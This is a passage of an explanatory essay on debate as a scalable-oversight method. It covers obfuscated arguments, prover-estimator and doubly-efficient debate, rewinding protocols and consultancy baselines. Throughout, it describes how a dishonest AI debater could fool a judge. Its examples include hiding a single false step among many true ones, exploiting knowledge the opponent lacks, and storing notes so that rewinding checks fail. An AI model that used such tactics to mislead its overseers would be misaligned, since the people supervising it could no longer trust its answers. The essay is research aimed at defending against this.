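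Obfuscated arguments differ from arguments that are merely long, ambiguous or persuasive. The prime-counting debate can cover an enormous range of numbers, but Bob always knows which half contains the error. Cross-examination can resolve ambiguity, but it doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, because every copy of Alice means the same thing by her words and none of them knows which step is false. A merely persuasive argument works only if the judge makes a mistake, so it is a problem for premise 2. With an obfuscated argument, a debater can beat an honest opponent even if the judge never errs, because any step the judge examines is very probably true.

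It may seem odd that Alice can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, where "if A then F" counts as false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks some statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely and claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false: the first if A is false, the second if A is true. Neither debater knows which. Alice then supports each step with two more. For A, she picks another 50% statement, B, and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is false, exactly one of these new steps is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false, and both debaters think each step is equally likely to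 be the false one.

In an ordinary subject, a dishonest debater would look for a claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if her answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She would then assume the claim and repeat the process. Eventually, she would either be defending something true or have collected enough plausible falsehoods to support her answer easily.

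### One false step in a thousand

In a simpler example, Alice makes an argument with 1,000 steps. All of them must be true, but one is false. Both debaters think each step is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob can challenge one step, which the judge then examines without error. He picks the false step one time in a thousand, so Alice wins 99.9% of these debates even though her claim is false.

Repeating the debate helps, but slowly. If Bob chooses at random each time, 100 debates have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of exposing Alice. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly 3,000 debates, which is more work than checking every step once.

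The judge learns almost nothing from checking one step. Suppose the judge initially gives a 50% chance that all 1,000 steps are true and a 50% chance that one is false. If a randomly chosen step turns out to be true, the chance that all the steps are true rises to 50.03%. After the judge has checked 500 different steps and found them all true, it is only 67%.

Choosing questions cleverly doesn't get around this. A theorem by Li and colleagues implies that a judge needs at least 800 checks to be right 90% of the time about such an argument, even if the judge can see the whole argument and has an honest debater's help. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the only way to learn about a step is to submit it for judgment. Bob can beat this bound only if he knows something about where the flaw is, and with an obfuscated argument he doesn't.

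If the judge rejects any long argument that the opponent doubts, liars can defeat true answers by expressing doubt. Suppose Alice is honest this time and all 1,000 of her steps are true, but Bob, now the liar, says there must be a mistake somewhere that he can't find. To the judge, this debate looks almost identical to the one in which Alice lied, because nearly all of her steps were true there too. But if the judge accepts any argument that the opponent fails to refute, liars can win with obfuscated arguments.

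The physics debates suggest that some true answers have no short argument, so the judge may not always be able to avoid long ones. Barnes and Christiano drew an honest argument about one puzzle as a tree, which had about 30 statements when less than half of it was filled in. The debaters' final disagreements were also narrow. At most, one debater gave a statement a nearly 100% chance of being true and the other gave it 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Small doubts add up even in a true argument. If a judge gives each of 1,000 steps an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%.

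A false argument can rest on a single hard-to-find error if its conclusion needs every step, but not if the conclusion would survive a few errors. Li and colleagues imagine a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a topic support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her, and ten tries raise this to about 95%. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support her claim, a single wrong one is enough to reverse the result, and a random check may have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it.

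### A number with hidden factors

Mathematics offers a cleaner case, because a test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. That would mean no number from 2 to 89 divides it (89 is enough because any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root). She splits this range into eight smaller ones, 2–12, 13–23 and so on up to 79–89, and claims that none of them contains a factor.

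Bob knows she is wrong because dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by *p* leaves a remainder of 1 for any odd prime *p*, but dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 leaves 2,274. He can't learn from this test which of the eight claims is false. With a number this small, he can find out by trying possible factors: 8,051 is 83 × 97, so the last claim is false. If the number were the product of two large, secret primes, the test would still be fast, but finding a factor might take longer than the debaters have. Alice could split the range into a million parts, claim that each contains no factor, and be right about all but one.

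This example depends on factoring being hard for typical products of two large random primes. Nobody has proved that it is, and even a proof that P differs from NP, which is still an open question, would not settle it. That proof would show that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast algorithm, but factoring might not be one of them. Better factoring methods also make the example fail for particular numbers, but Alice can choose larger ones unless factoring becomes about as easy as testing for primes.

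Obfuscated arguments rely on problems where it is easy to know that a solution exists but hard to find it. There is no reason to expect such problems only in cryptography. Nobody chose the problems in the physics debates for their computational difficulty, but debaters who knew the answer from one line of reasoning still couldn't find the error in another.

### Early replies

Barnes and Christiano do not expect the factoring argument itself to fool anyone. Bob could explain to the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in the proof behind his test is therefore evidence that the proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor gives the judge little evidence about her claims.

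One reader of *Debate update* suggested making this a general remedy, with Bob starting a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated whenever it looks that way. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that Bob could always justify his suspicion. Bob may know from experience that analyzing a certain puzzle in terms of forces gets messy and that using energy is cleaner. An expert would recognize this as a good reason, but the judge has never solved such a puzzle and can't check it.

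Bob might do better by showing that Alice's style of argument also "proves" a falsehood. The 2024 paper *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* applies this idea to factoring. Bob multiplies two large primes and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. If she says that none of the ranges contains a factor, he reveals the factors, and the judge learns that she makes such claims without knowing whether they are true.

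This defeats an Alice who bluffs every time, but it has three limitations. First, she can answer "I don't know". That should count against her only if the judge has reason to think the new number is about as hard to factor as the original, and according to the discussion below the essay, nobody had found a useful way to make this condition precise. Second, Bob's number must look just like a naturally occurring one, or Alice will bluff only when it is safe. Third, Bob must be able to make up a problem of the right kind whose solution he knows. This is easy for factoring, but the essay gives an example, based on the scrambling functions used in cryptography, where it is hard to find even one problem together with its solution. It is also unclear what the equivalent would be for a confusing argument about icebergs.

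Another reader proposed that before the debate starts, both debaters write out their arguments in full, in language the judge can understand. Each could then search the other's text for an unsupported statement. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters are limited to fast algorithms, the questions that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to the class MA, which is roughly NP for a judge who can flip coins. Debate may still save the judge a lot of reading, but the judge can no longer use it to evaluate arguments far larger than anything the debaters could produce. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can be trusted when its argument is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

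*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a later research plan, from Anthropic and New York University, in which the judge leaves a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This removes the pressure to accept an obfuscated argument just because nobody refuted it, which is sensible when the judge is deciding whether to act on a proposal. But it doesn't help the judge recognize a long true argument, so correct answers that need one also go undecided. A dishonest debater may also be content with a draw. In a 2021 interview with Filan, a researcher who hosts an AI safety podcast, Barnes said she worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

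All these replies leave the rules of debate largely unchanged. Later researchers changed the rules more radically. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the opponent assigns probabilities to the steps instead of having to find the false one.

### How common would they be?

Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without checking every statement. Dishonest debaters also used the tactic in free-form debates, but it mattered less there because they had many other ways to confuse the judge.

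This is far from a measurement. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes answered that they had not done so systematically. She told Filan that the team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a practiced debater could become good at producing them. She didn't think they had shown this in a way that should convince other people, though she remained pessimistic.

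Later papers sometimes state the problem more strongly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and take this as a sign that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. UK AISI regards obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of a full examination. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an opponent can do no better than guess at random. All three cite the 2020 work for the problem, so they show that specialists take it seriously but add no independent evidence of how often it occurs.

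The severe cases may be unusual because, as one commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out, Alice must spread her error thinly over many steps. This is easy with ranges of numbers, but in many subjects a lie may quickly contradict something else she has said. The reply distinguished these from weaker cases, which probably occur often. A model asked to find the best design may offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can then beat it, so a developer can test for the problem by checking whether the verdict changes when the other side gets the extra time. In the factoring case, by contrast, Bob gains almost nothing from extra time until he finds a factor.

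Much expert knowledge doesn't take the form of an argument. A physicist may be right to feel 90% sure of an answer because of patterns noticed in hundreds of earlier problems, but be unable to write a justification that a layperson could check step by step. A trained model is likely to hold a lot of knowledge in this form, since training strengthens habits that gave good predictions but keeps no record of the evidence. If such a model has to defend its judgment in steps that people understand, the argument may be long, and its structure may have little to do with how the model reached the answer. The model's expertise would then be of little use for finding an opponent's false step.

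A ten-year research plan seems especially vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. It may depend on hundreds of assumptions about methods, costs and the order of the work, and an experienced scientist can sense that the plan will fail without being able to identify the wrong assumption. An experiment could measure how often this happens by training one side to build obfuscated arguments and giving equally capable experts a fixed time to find the error. Barnes said she would welcome systematic tests of this kind. She also warned that it might not be reassuring if human debaters failed to produce convincing obfuscated arguments, because people may be worse at it than AI models.

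## Protocols meant to defeat obfuscated arguments

Researchers have proposed two main changes to the rules of debate to address obfuscated arguments. *Doubly-efficient debate* (2023) guarantees that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, but only if the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Prover-estimator debate* (2025) doesn't require the whole argument, because the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be true instead of looking for the flaw, but some true arguments lose under its rules.

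### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater use an exponential number of steps, which real models can't do. If refuting a lie takes far more work than telling it, a liar can beat an honest opponent with the same amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, therefore sets a stricter requirement. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit, and the judge must do much less work than the debaters. The guarantee would still hold if the liar were far more capable than expected.

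The theory models the judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The debaters can consult it as often as they like, which represents trained models predicting what a person would say. Only the judge's consultations use human time. If an answer takes *T* steps to work out, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one, as in the circuit check described earlier. Here, though, some steps call for human judgment, and Alice has to predict the person's answer to each of them.

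The honest debater needs roughly *T* log *T* steps of computation, while the number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is.

Because people's answers vary, another version has Alice predict a probability for each judgment. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes a study because of its methods. She predicts a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. Small errors in many predictions can add up, so the number of judgments grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how strongly the final answer responds to such errors. The theorem describes only this growth, and even a constant number of judgments can be too large to be practical. With the figures in the written protocol, settling one challenge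 would take about 20 million judgments even if *K* were 1.

This protocol defeats an obfuscated argument only when the full argument is short enough to write down, so that Bob can check every step. In the factoring example with large primes, the full list of divisions is too long for either debater to produce, and the theorem doesn't cover Alice's shortened argument about ranges of numbers. The same problem arises if a model can reach a conclusion in minutes but would need millions of pages to justify it in steps a person could follow. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledged this limit and left open whether an honest debater could win efficiently without a full transcript.

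### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for such cases. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Bob is like a code reviewer who is fairly sure that a long function contains a bug but can't say where. The reviewer can still doubt the code and ask for more tests.

The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice states whether a claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
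2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This also determines a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case. This tests whether his new estimates fit his old one.
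5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. After *d* rounds of splitting, Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high or too low, and the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true.

Alice receives a payoff at each stage, and Bob receives the negative of hers. The payoffs depend on ρ, a number the designers set in advance that determines how stable an argument has to be. Let *r* = 1/ρ.

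- At the start, a computer draws "true" or "false" using Bob's first probability. Alice receives *r*^(*d*+1) if the result matches her answer, and nothing otherwise.
- In each round of splitting, with *k* counting down from *d* to 1, she receives *r*^*k* × *s* × (*v* − *p*). Here *p* is Bob's probability for the current claim and *v* is 1 if the claim is true in the combination drawn in step 4, and 0 if not. The sign *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
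- At the end, she receives *s* × (*v* − *p*), where *v* now comes from the judge.

Since *r* is less than 1, later stages count more. If Bob lies early, he must eventually contradict himself or the judge, and the later penalty outweighs what he gained by lying.

### A program with five parts

Suppose Alice claims that a tax program is correct, which requires all five of its parts to work. She and her opponent, Bob, know from a test that exactly one part is faulty, but neither knows which. The judge has time to examine only one part. If Bob had to pick the faulty part, he would lose four debates out of five.

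In prover-estimator debate, with one round of splitting and ρ = 2, it goes like this:

| Stage | What the debaters do | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice says the program is correct. Bob gives this a probability of 0%. | 0 |
| Splitting | Alice says 0% is too low and makes one subclaim for each part. Bob says exactly one part is faulty and each is equally likely to be the one, so each has an 80% chance of working. The program fails in every combination, as he predicted. | ½ × (0 − 0) = 0 |
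| End | Alice picks part 3 and says 80% is too low. The judge examines it. | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 |

At the end, Alice gains 0.2 if part 3 works and loses 0.8 if it doesn't, which averages to zero. If she said "too high" instead, the signs would reverse and the average would still be zero. If she had admitted at the start that the program was faulty, she would have received *r*² = 0.25. Lying therefore earns her less money on average, even though Bob still has no idea where the fault is.

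Bob has to give odds on combinations of parts, because five separate estimates would not be enough. If he treated the parts as independent and gave each an 80% chance of working, all five would work in 33% of the draws (0.8⁵). This would contradict his original 0%, and Alice would gain about 0.16 on average.

### What the theorem guarantees

The first half of the main theorem, *completeness*, guarantees a minimum average reward for honesty. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and her way of splitting the claim is stable enough, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) whatever Bob does, even if he has unlimited computing power.

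*Soundness* means that lying doesn't pay. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who holds her average payoff to at most

*a*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where *a* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is a small error that more computation can reduce. With the settings used above (ρ = 2 and one round of splitting), an Alice who is always right and whose arguments are stable enough can earn at least 0.25 per debate, while one who is right 60% of the time can earn no more than 0.15 plus η. This half needs no assumption about stability, and it holds even if nobody can answer Alice's subclaims.

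Together, the two halves make answering correctly Alice's best strategy when she must commit to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best response (a *Stackelberg equilibrium*). Premise 1 therefore requires much less of Bob. He only has to give odds that Alice can't improve on, rather than find a flaw in a wrong answer.

The guarantee applies to average payoffs over many questions, so a single debate may still reward a wrong answer. But a developer can tell from the average whether training has worked, because Alice's payoff falls below a known threshold if she is often wrong or can't find stable arguments.

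### Stable and unstable arguments

Now suppose that all five parts of the program work and Alice knows it. Bob lies and gives the same odds as before. Alice receives nothing at the start or for splitting the claim. At the end, she says that 80% is too low, the judge finds that the part works, and she gains 0.2. This is less than the 0.25 she would have earned against an honest Bob. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because an argument that needs all five parts is not stable enough for ρ = 2. If the program had 100 parts, Bob could deny the true conclusion with almost no penalty by adding a little doubt to each part. He could give each a 99% chance of working while still insisting that one was faulty, and Alice would gain only 0.01.

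The outcome is different if Alice has five pieces of evidence and any three would establish her claim. To deny the claim, Bob has to say that at least three are false, so he must give at least one piece a probability of 40% or less. If all five are true, Alice can pick that piece and gain at least 0.6.

*Stability* makes this difference precise. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. When all *q* subclaims are necessary, ρ has to be *q*. When any three of five true subclaims are enough, ρ can be as low as 5/3.

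Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose 60 out of 90 do. To deny the claim, Bob has to cast doubt on at least 15 of the 60, or a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if the count were 600 out of 900, whereas in a chain of necessary steps ρ grows with every step.

Splitting a long chain more gradually doesn't solve the problem. Alice could divide an argument with 1,000 necessary steps in half ten times, so that ρ was only 2 at each split. But the guaranteed reward for honesty would then be 1/2¹¹, or about 1 in 2,000, and the protocol would have little advantage over checking steps at random.

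The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed in a version dated July 2026. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the ones before it. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. In the program example, Bob gives each part an overall 80% chance of working, but the chance that a part works given that all the earlier ones do falls from 80% for the first part to 75%, 67%, 50% and finally 0%.

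### How many true arguments would pass?

Beth Barnes, whose experiments had revealed the problem, praised the mathematics in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) but did not think it settled much about obfuscated arguments. She wrote that a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part had always been accepting the honest arguments that look similar, and she didn't think the new protocol made this possible for her original examples. Proofs and other arguments in which every step must be correct would fail the stability test.

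Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote UK AISI's safety case sketch, which relies on a solution to obfuscated arguments, thought it should greatly change most people's view. He suggested that Barnes might have been unusual in already seeing the problem as one of rejecting true arguments.

Barnes's objection is strong, and the theorem does not resolve it. Still, the protocol does more than reject suspicious arguments. It rewards honest ones that are stable, and it doesn't require the judge to recognize which arguments are obfuscated.

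An honest prover needs only one stable way to split the claim, even if many others are unstable. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that such a split exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method of building a reliable machine from unreliable parts by taking a vote among their outputs. Barnes accepted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

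But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that reuse the same faulty data are not ten separate reasons to believe a claim, and it is unclear whether a non-expert could tell. Pfau proposed testing how often stable arguments exist by asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the book's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a valid proof that the book doesn't use, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof was more natural. Pfau could not say what independent evidence would look like in that case.

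There may be no stable argument for some of what a model has learned. Barnes cites Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. The model might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for the translation that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with proofs but not with a research plan in which hundreds of informal assumptions all have to hold.

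### The cost of a good estimator

Training could require far fewer debates when arguments are stable. Suppose Alice splits each claim into ten true subclaims, any six of which would be enough, and does this six times. Since ρ is 2, training would need on the order of 2⁶ = 64 debates to get a useful signal. If Bob had to guess where the flaw was, training would need about 10⁶, or a million.

Bob's side requires much more computation. The theorem's limit on the size of his strategy includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), partly because he must give odds on every combination of subclaims. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. The limit also grows as η shrinks, and η has to be small compared with the reward for honesty. These are upper bounds, so a trained model might need much less, but that isn't guaranteed.

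The proof also does not provide a way to find this Bob. It starts him with equal odds on every combination. Whenever one of Alice's possible strategies could detect an average error in his odds, the proof adjusts them, and it shows that a limited number of adjustments is enough. But each adjustment requires the true answers, which nobody has. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will produce one, so premise 3 remains open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best response.

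The theorem also assumes that Bob can draw on whatever Alice knows. If she secretly knew that part 3 of the tax program was faulty, she could call the program correct, pick part 3 and say that Bob's 80% was too high. She would gain 0.8, over three times the reward for honesty. When a reader raised this kind of case, Irving replied that the debaters must be similar models and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. The protocol would not protect a judge if Alice were a stronger or very different model.

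### Outside sources and learned judgment

The theorems about checking a single adviser with random questions work by rewriting the problem as an equation. They fail when the problem involves a black box, such as a person's judgment or a web search, because nobody can write that as a formula. A theorem *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone can consult such a black box, whatever is inside it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recounts that UK AISI's alignment team considers relativizing a requirement for any result of this kind to be relevant to AI safety.

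The original debate theorem relativizes, meaning it still holds when the participants can query an oracle, or black box. This is because the debaters only take turns making moves, and the judge can query the oracle about the final position. Doubly-efficient debate includes an oracle from the start. The proof for prover-estimator debate also treats human judgment as an oracle, and it allows Alice's abilities to be any set of functions, as long as Bob can use them too. The proof therefore still holds if both debaters have a search engine or the same learned intuition, but it might fail if only Alice does.

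Relativizing also does not make the oracle correct. One reader asked what would happen if people consistently rated unpleasant claims as improbable, since Alice could choose her subclaims to exploit this. Irving called this a big issue and said such a bias could make even a complete examination of the argument unsafe, without any of the shortcuts debate takes.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used small Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long passages from QuALITY. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and trained the estimator's probabilities to match the verdicts of two stronger commercial models. They trained the smallest model for up to 100 rounds, updating the prover once for every five updates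 to the estimator.

Neither the prover nor the estimator clearly learned anything. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the original claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't support their broad conclusion that there is a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can achieve, and that their failure is not just a matter of scale. Training barely changed the smallest prover's behavior, so the experiment can't show where successful training would lead. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds, and the researchers list computing power, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among their limitations. They also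 trained the estimator on the correct labels for its subclaims instead of the protocol's payoffs, and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The study shows that small models struggle to play the game at all, but it doesn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscation.

### Checking one model without an opponent

Two theoretical papers from 2026 propose protocols without an opposing debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They instead let a judge check a single untrusted model, provided the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments in it change.

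Suppose a result stays correct even if 1% of the judgments are wrong. If the model reports a false result, more than 1% of the judgments it cites must be wrong, so 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding an error. The judge must also make sure that the model doesn't change its account to suit the checks, which is difficult because later questions may depend on earlier answers. The protocols use mathematical checksums to hold the model to one account.

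*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient protocol. The judge saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores that state before asking another. As in cross-examination, the model can't adjust its answers to fit one another because it doesn't remember the earlier ones. The number of human judgments depends on how robust the computation is, not on its length.

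They tested this using an image classifier, based on the 2018 digit experiment, in place of the human judge. In computations with up to 67 million calls to the classifier, the checker needed a median of about 76 calls. Checking was faster than running the computation directly only when the computation made more than roughly seven million calls. At the largest size, it took an eighth as long. The computations were built to be robust, and the test did not involve a model trained to deceive.

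Robustness excludes many of the same arguments as stability, including any chain of 1,000 steps in which one error is fatal. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no protocol with a single model can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box, the judge may have to check them all. These methods also require the model to carry out the full computation, including predicting every human judgment, so they don't help when the full argument is too long to produce. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee from rewinding fails if a dishonest model can store notes somewhere the judge does not reset.

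## What debate is compared with: one adviser, or no adviser

Suppose judges pick the right answer in 80% of debates. The debaters helped a lot if the judges would have scored 50% alone, but not at all if they would have scored 80%. Experimenters therefore also test judges on the same questions with one adviser or no adviser, and how good debate looks depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

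| Comparison | What the judge receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | The question and the possible answers | Whether the stronger models help at all |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser's case for an answer picked at random, which is right half the time | Whether an opponent helps a judge who can't presume that the adviser is right |
| Open consultancy | One adviser's case for the answer it has chosen | Whether debate beats simply asking the model |
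| Double consultancy | Two cases, one for each answer, by advisers who never see each other's arguments | Whether the exchange between debaters adds anything to hearing both sides |
| Expert ceiling | The evidence the judge normally lacks | How much room for improvement is left |

The judge's accuracy after a debate is compared with two other scores, direct judging at the low end and the expert ceiling at the high end. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories. Its "naive" judge saw only a question and two answers, while its "expert" judge also received the full story. If a judge scores 50% alone, 80% after a debate and 90% with the story, debate has closed three quarters of the gap. When the judge already sees all the evidence, the ceiling has to come from another source, such as an answer key.

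*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced assigned consultancy, in which a single adviser is assigned a statement to defend, as a worst-case version of RLHF. The adviser stands in for a model that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. The adviser could write 1,500 characters per turn, twice as many as each debater, to keep the amount of reading equal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still uses this design.

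*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced double consultancy, in which the judge reads two opposing one-sided cases together. The judge could not see the story and was right 68% of the time with a single assigned adviser. Accuracy rose to 72% when separate verdicts on the two cases were averaged, to 75% with double consultancy, and to 77% with debate. Seven of the nine percentage points gained therefore required no exchange of arguments. The last two may not come from the exchange either, because the debaters and advisers had trained on different games. However, the debaters were small models, and better ones might make more use of the chance to reply.

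### Assigned and chosen answers

A judge who believes every adviser scores 50% if the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If the adviser instead chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge scores 80% without being any better at judging.

Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the judge believes any case heard alone but recognizes the true one when both are side by side. The judge would then be right 100% of the time with debate and 50% with consultancy, even if the debaters never answered each other. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, observe that such a result shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

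More generally, let the adviser be right a fraction *a* of the time, and let the judge approve right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*, as in the first section. The judge's accuracy is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

When the adviser is assigned an answer to argue for, *a* is ½ and the formula becomes ½ + (*t* − *f*)/2. Assigned consultancy therefore measures the gap between *t* and *f*, which is also the model's incentive to be right. When the adviser chooses its answer, its own accuracy can hide that gap, as a comparison of two judges shows.

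| Judge | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Accuracy, assigned adviser | Accuracy, adviser right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Discriminates | 80% | 30% | 75% | 78% |

The second judge is less accurate, as the last column shows, but much more useful for training. Out of 100 chosen answers, 20 are wrong. The first judge approves all 20, so the model gets the same reward for wrong answers as for right ones, and the reward does not push it to improve. The second judge approves only six of the wrong answers. It also rejects 16 right answers, which slows training, but right answers are still rewarded more often than wrong ones.

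Elasky and colleagues report *macro-F1* instead of accuracy to avoid rewarding judges who simply agree. The F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the judge rejects most of them and rejects little else. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right answers, weighting the two equally however many answers of each kind there are. In the example with chosen answers, the first judge gets 0.44 and the second 0.71. For similar reasons, Kenton and colleagues in 2026 tracked the correlation between verdicts and the truth.

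As models improve, it becomes harder for an oversight method to do better than simply accepting the model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that researchers should check whether a method does so. They also reanalyzed the trial by Bowman and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant outscored both the assistant and people working alone. On the specialized exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. The gain may therefore have come partly from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the assistant's answers to the rest, although the longer conversations may also have been about harder questions.

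### Roger's case for a free choice

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy, and that the latter can sometimes beat debate. The proposal involves training:

1. The adviser picks an answer and writes a justification.
2. The judge says how likely the answer is to be right, and this number is the adviser's reward.
3. After training, the user asks the adviser which answer it would defend and accepts that answer without consulting the judge.

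If the best argument for the true answer is more convincing than the best argument for the false one, even an adviser inclined to deceive gets more reward for telling the truth.

Because the user relies on what the adviser has learned from many verdicts, the judge can be very unreliable on any single question. Suppose the judge's ratings average 51 out of 100 for true cases and 49 for false ones, but each rating varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10. A judge who compares a true case with a false one picks the truth only about 56% of the time. An adviser that can't predict the random variation does best by always defending the truth, so a user who accepts its choice is always right. Roger acknowledges that this example unrealistically assumes that seeing the two cases together doesn't change how convincing the judge finds each one.

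In another example, the judge reads only Spanish, nearly all the evidence is in other languages, and the adviser doesn't know which evidence the judge will understand. Debate does little better than chance, but the adviser still defends the truth in case the judge can read the evidence.

A researcher who worked on the earlier experiments replied that trained debate has the same advantage, because rewarding a debater for winning also teaches it which answer to choose. The researcher argued that open consultancy should therefore be compared with debate in which the debaters also choose their answers, and Roger agreed.

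The same researcher defended assigning answers at random. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user can score 90% by believing it, without supervising it at all. Starting both methods from even odds makes it easier to see how much information each gives the judge. Roger accepted this as a way to test whether debate works, but maintained that someone who wants answers from an untrusted expert should compare debate with the best alternative. That seems right, so a win over assigned consultancy alone is not a reason to use debate.

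### An adviser that wants to deceive

Experiments with open consultancy usually leave out the training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) reused transcripts from assigned consultancy, keeping those in which the adviser had defended the answer it would have given anyway. The adviser was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of questions with images. Judges were about as convinced by the adviser when it was wrong as when it was right.

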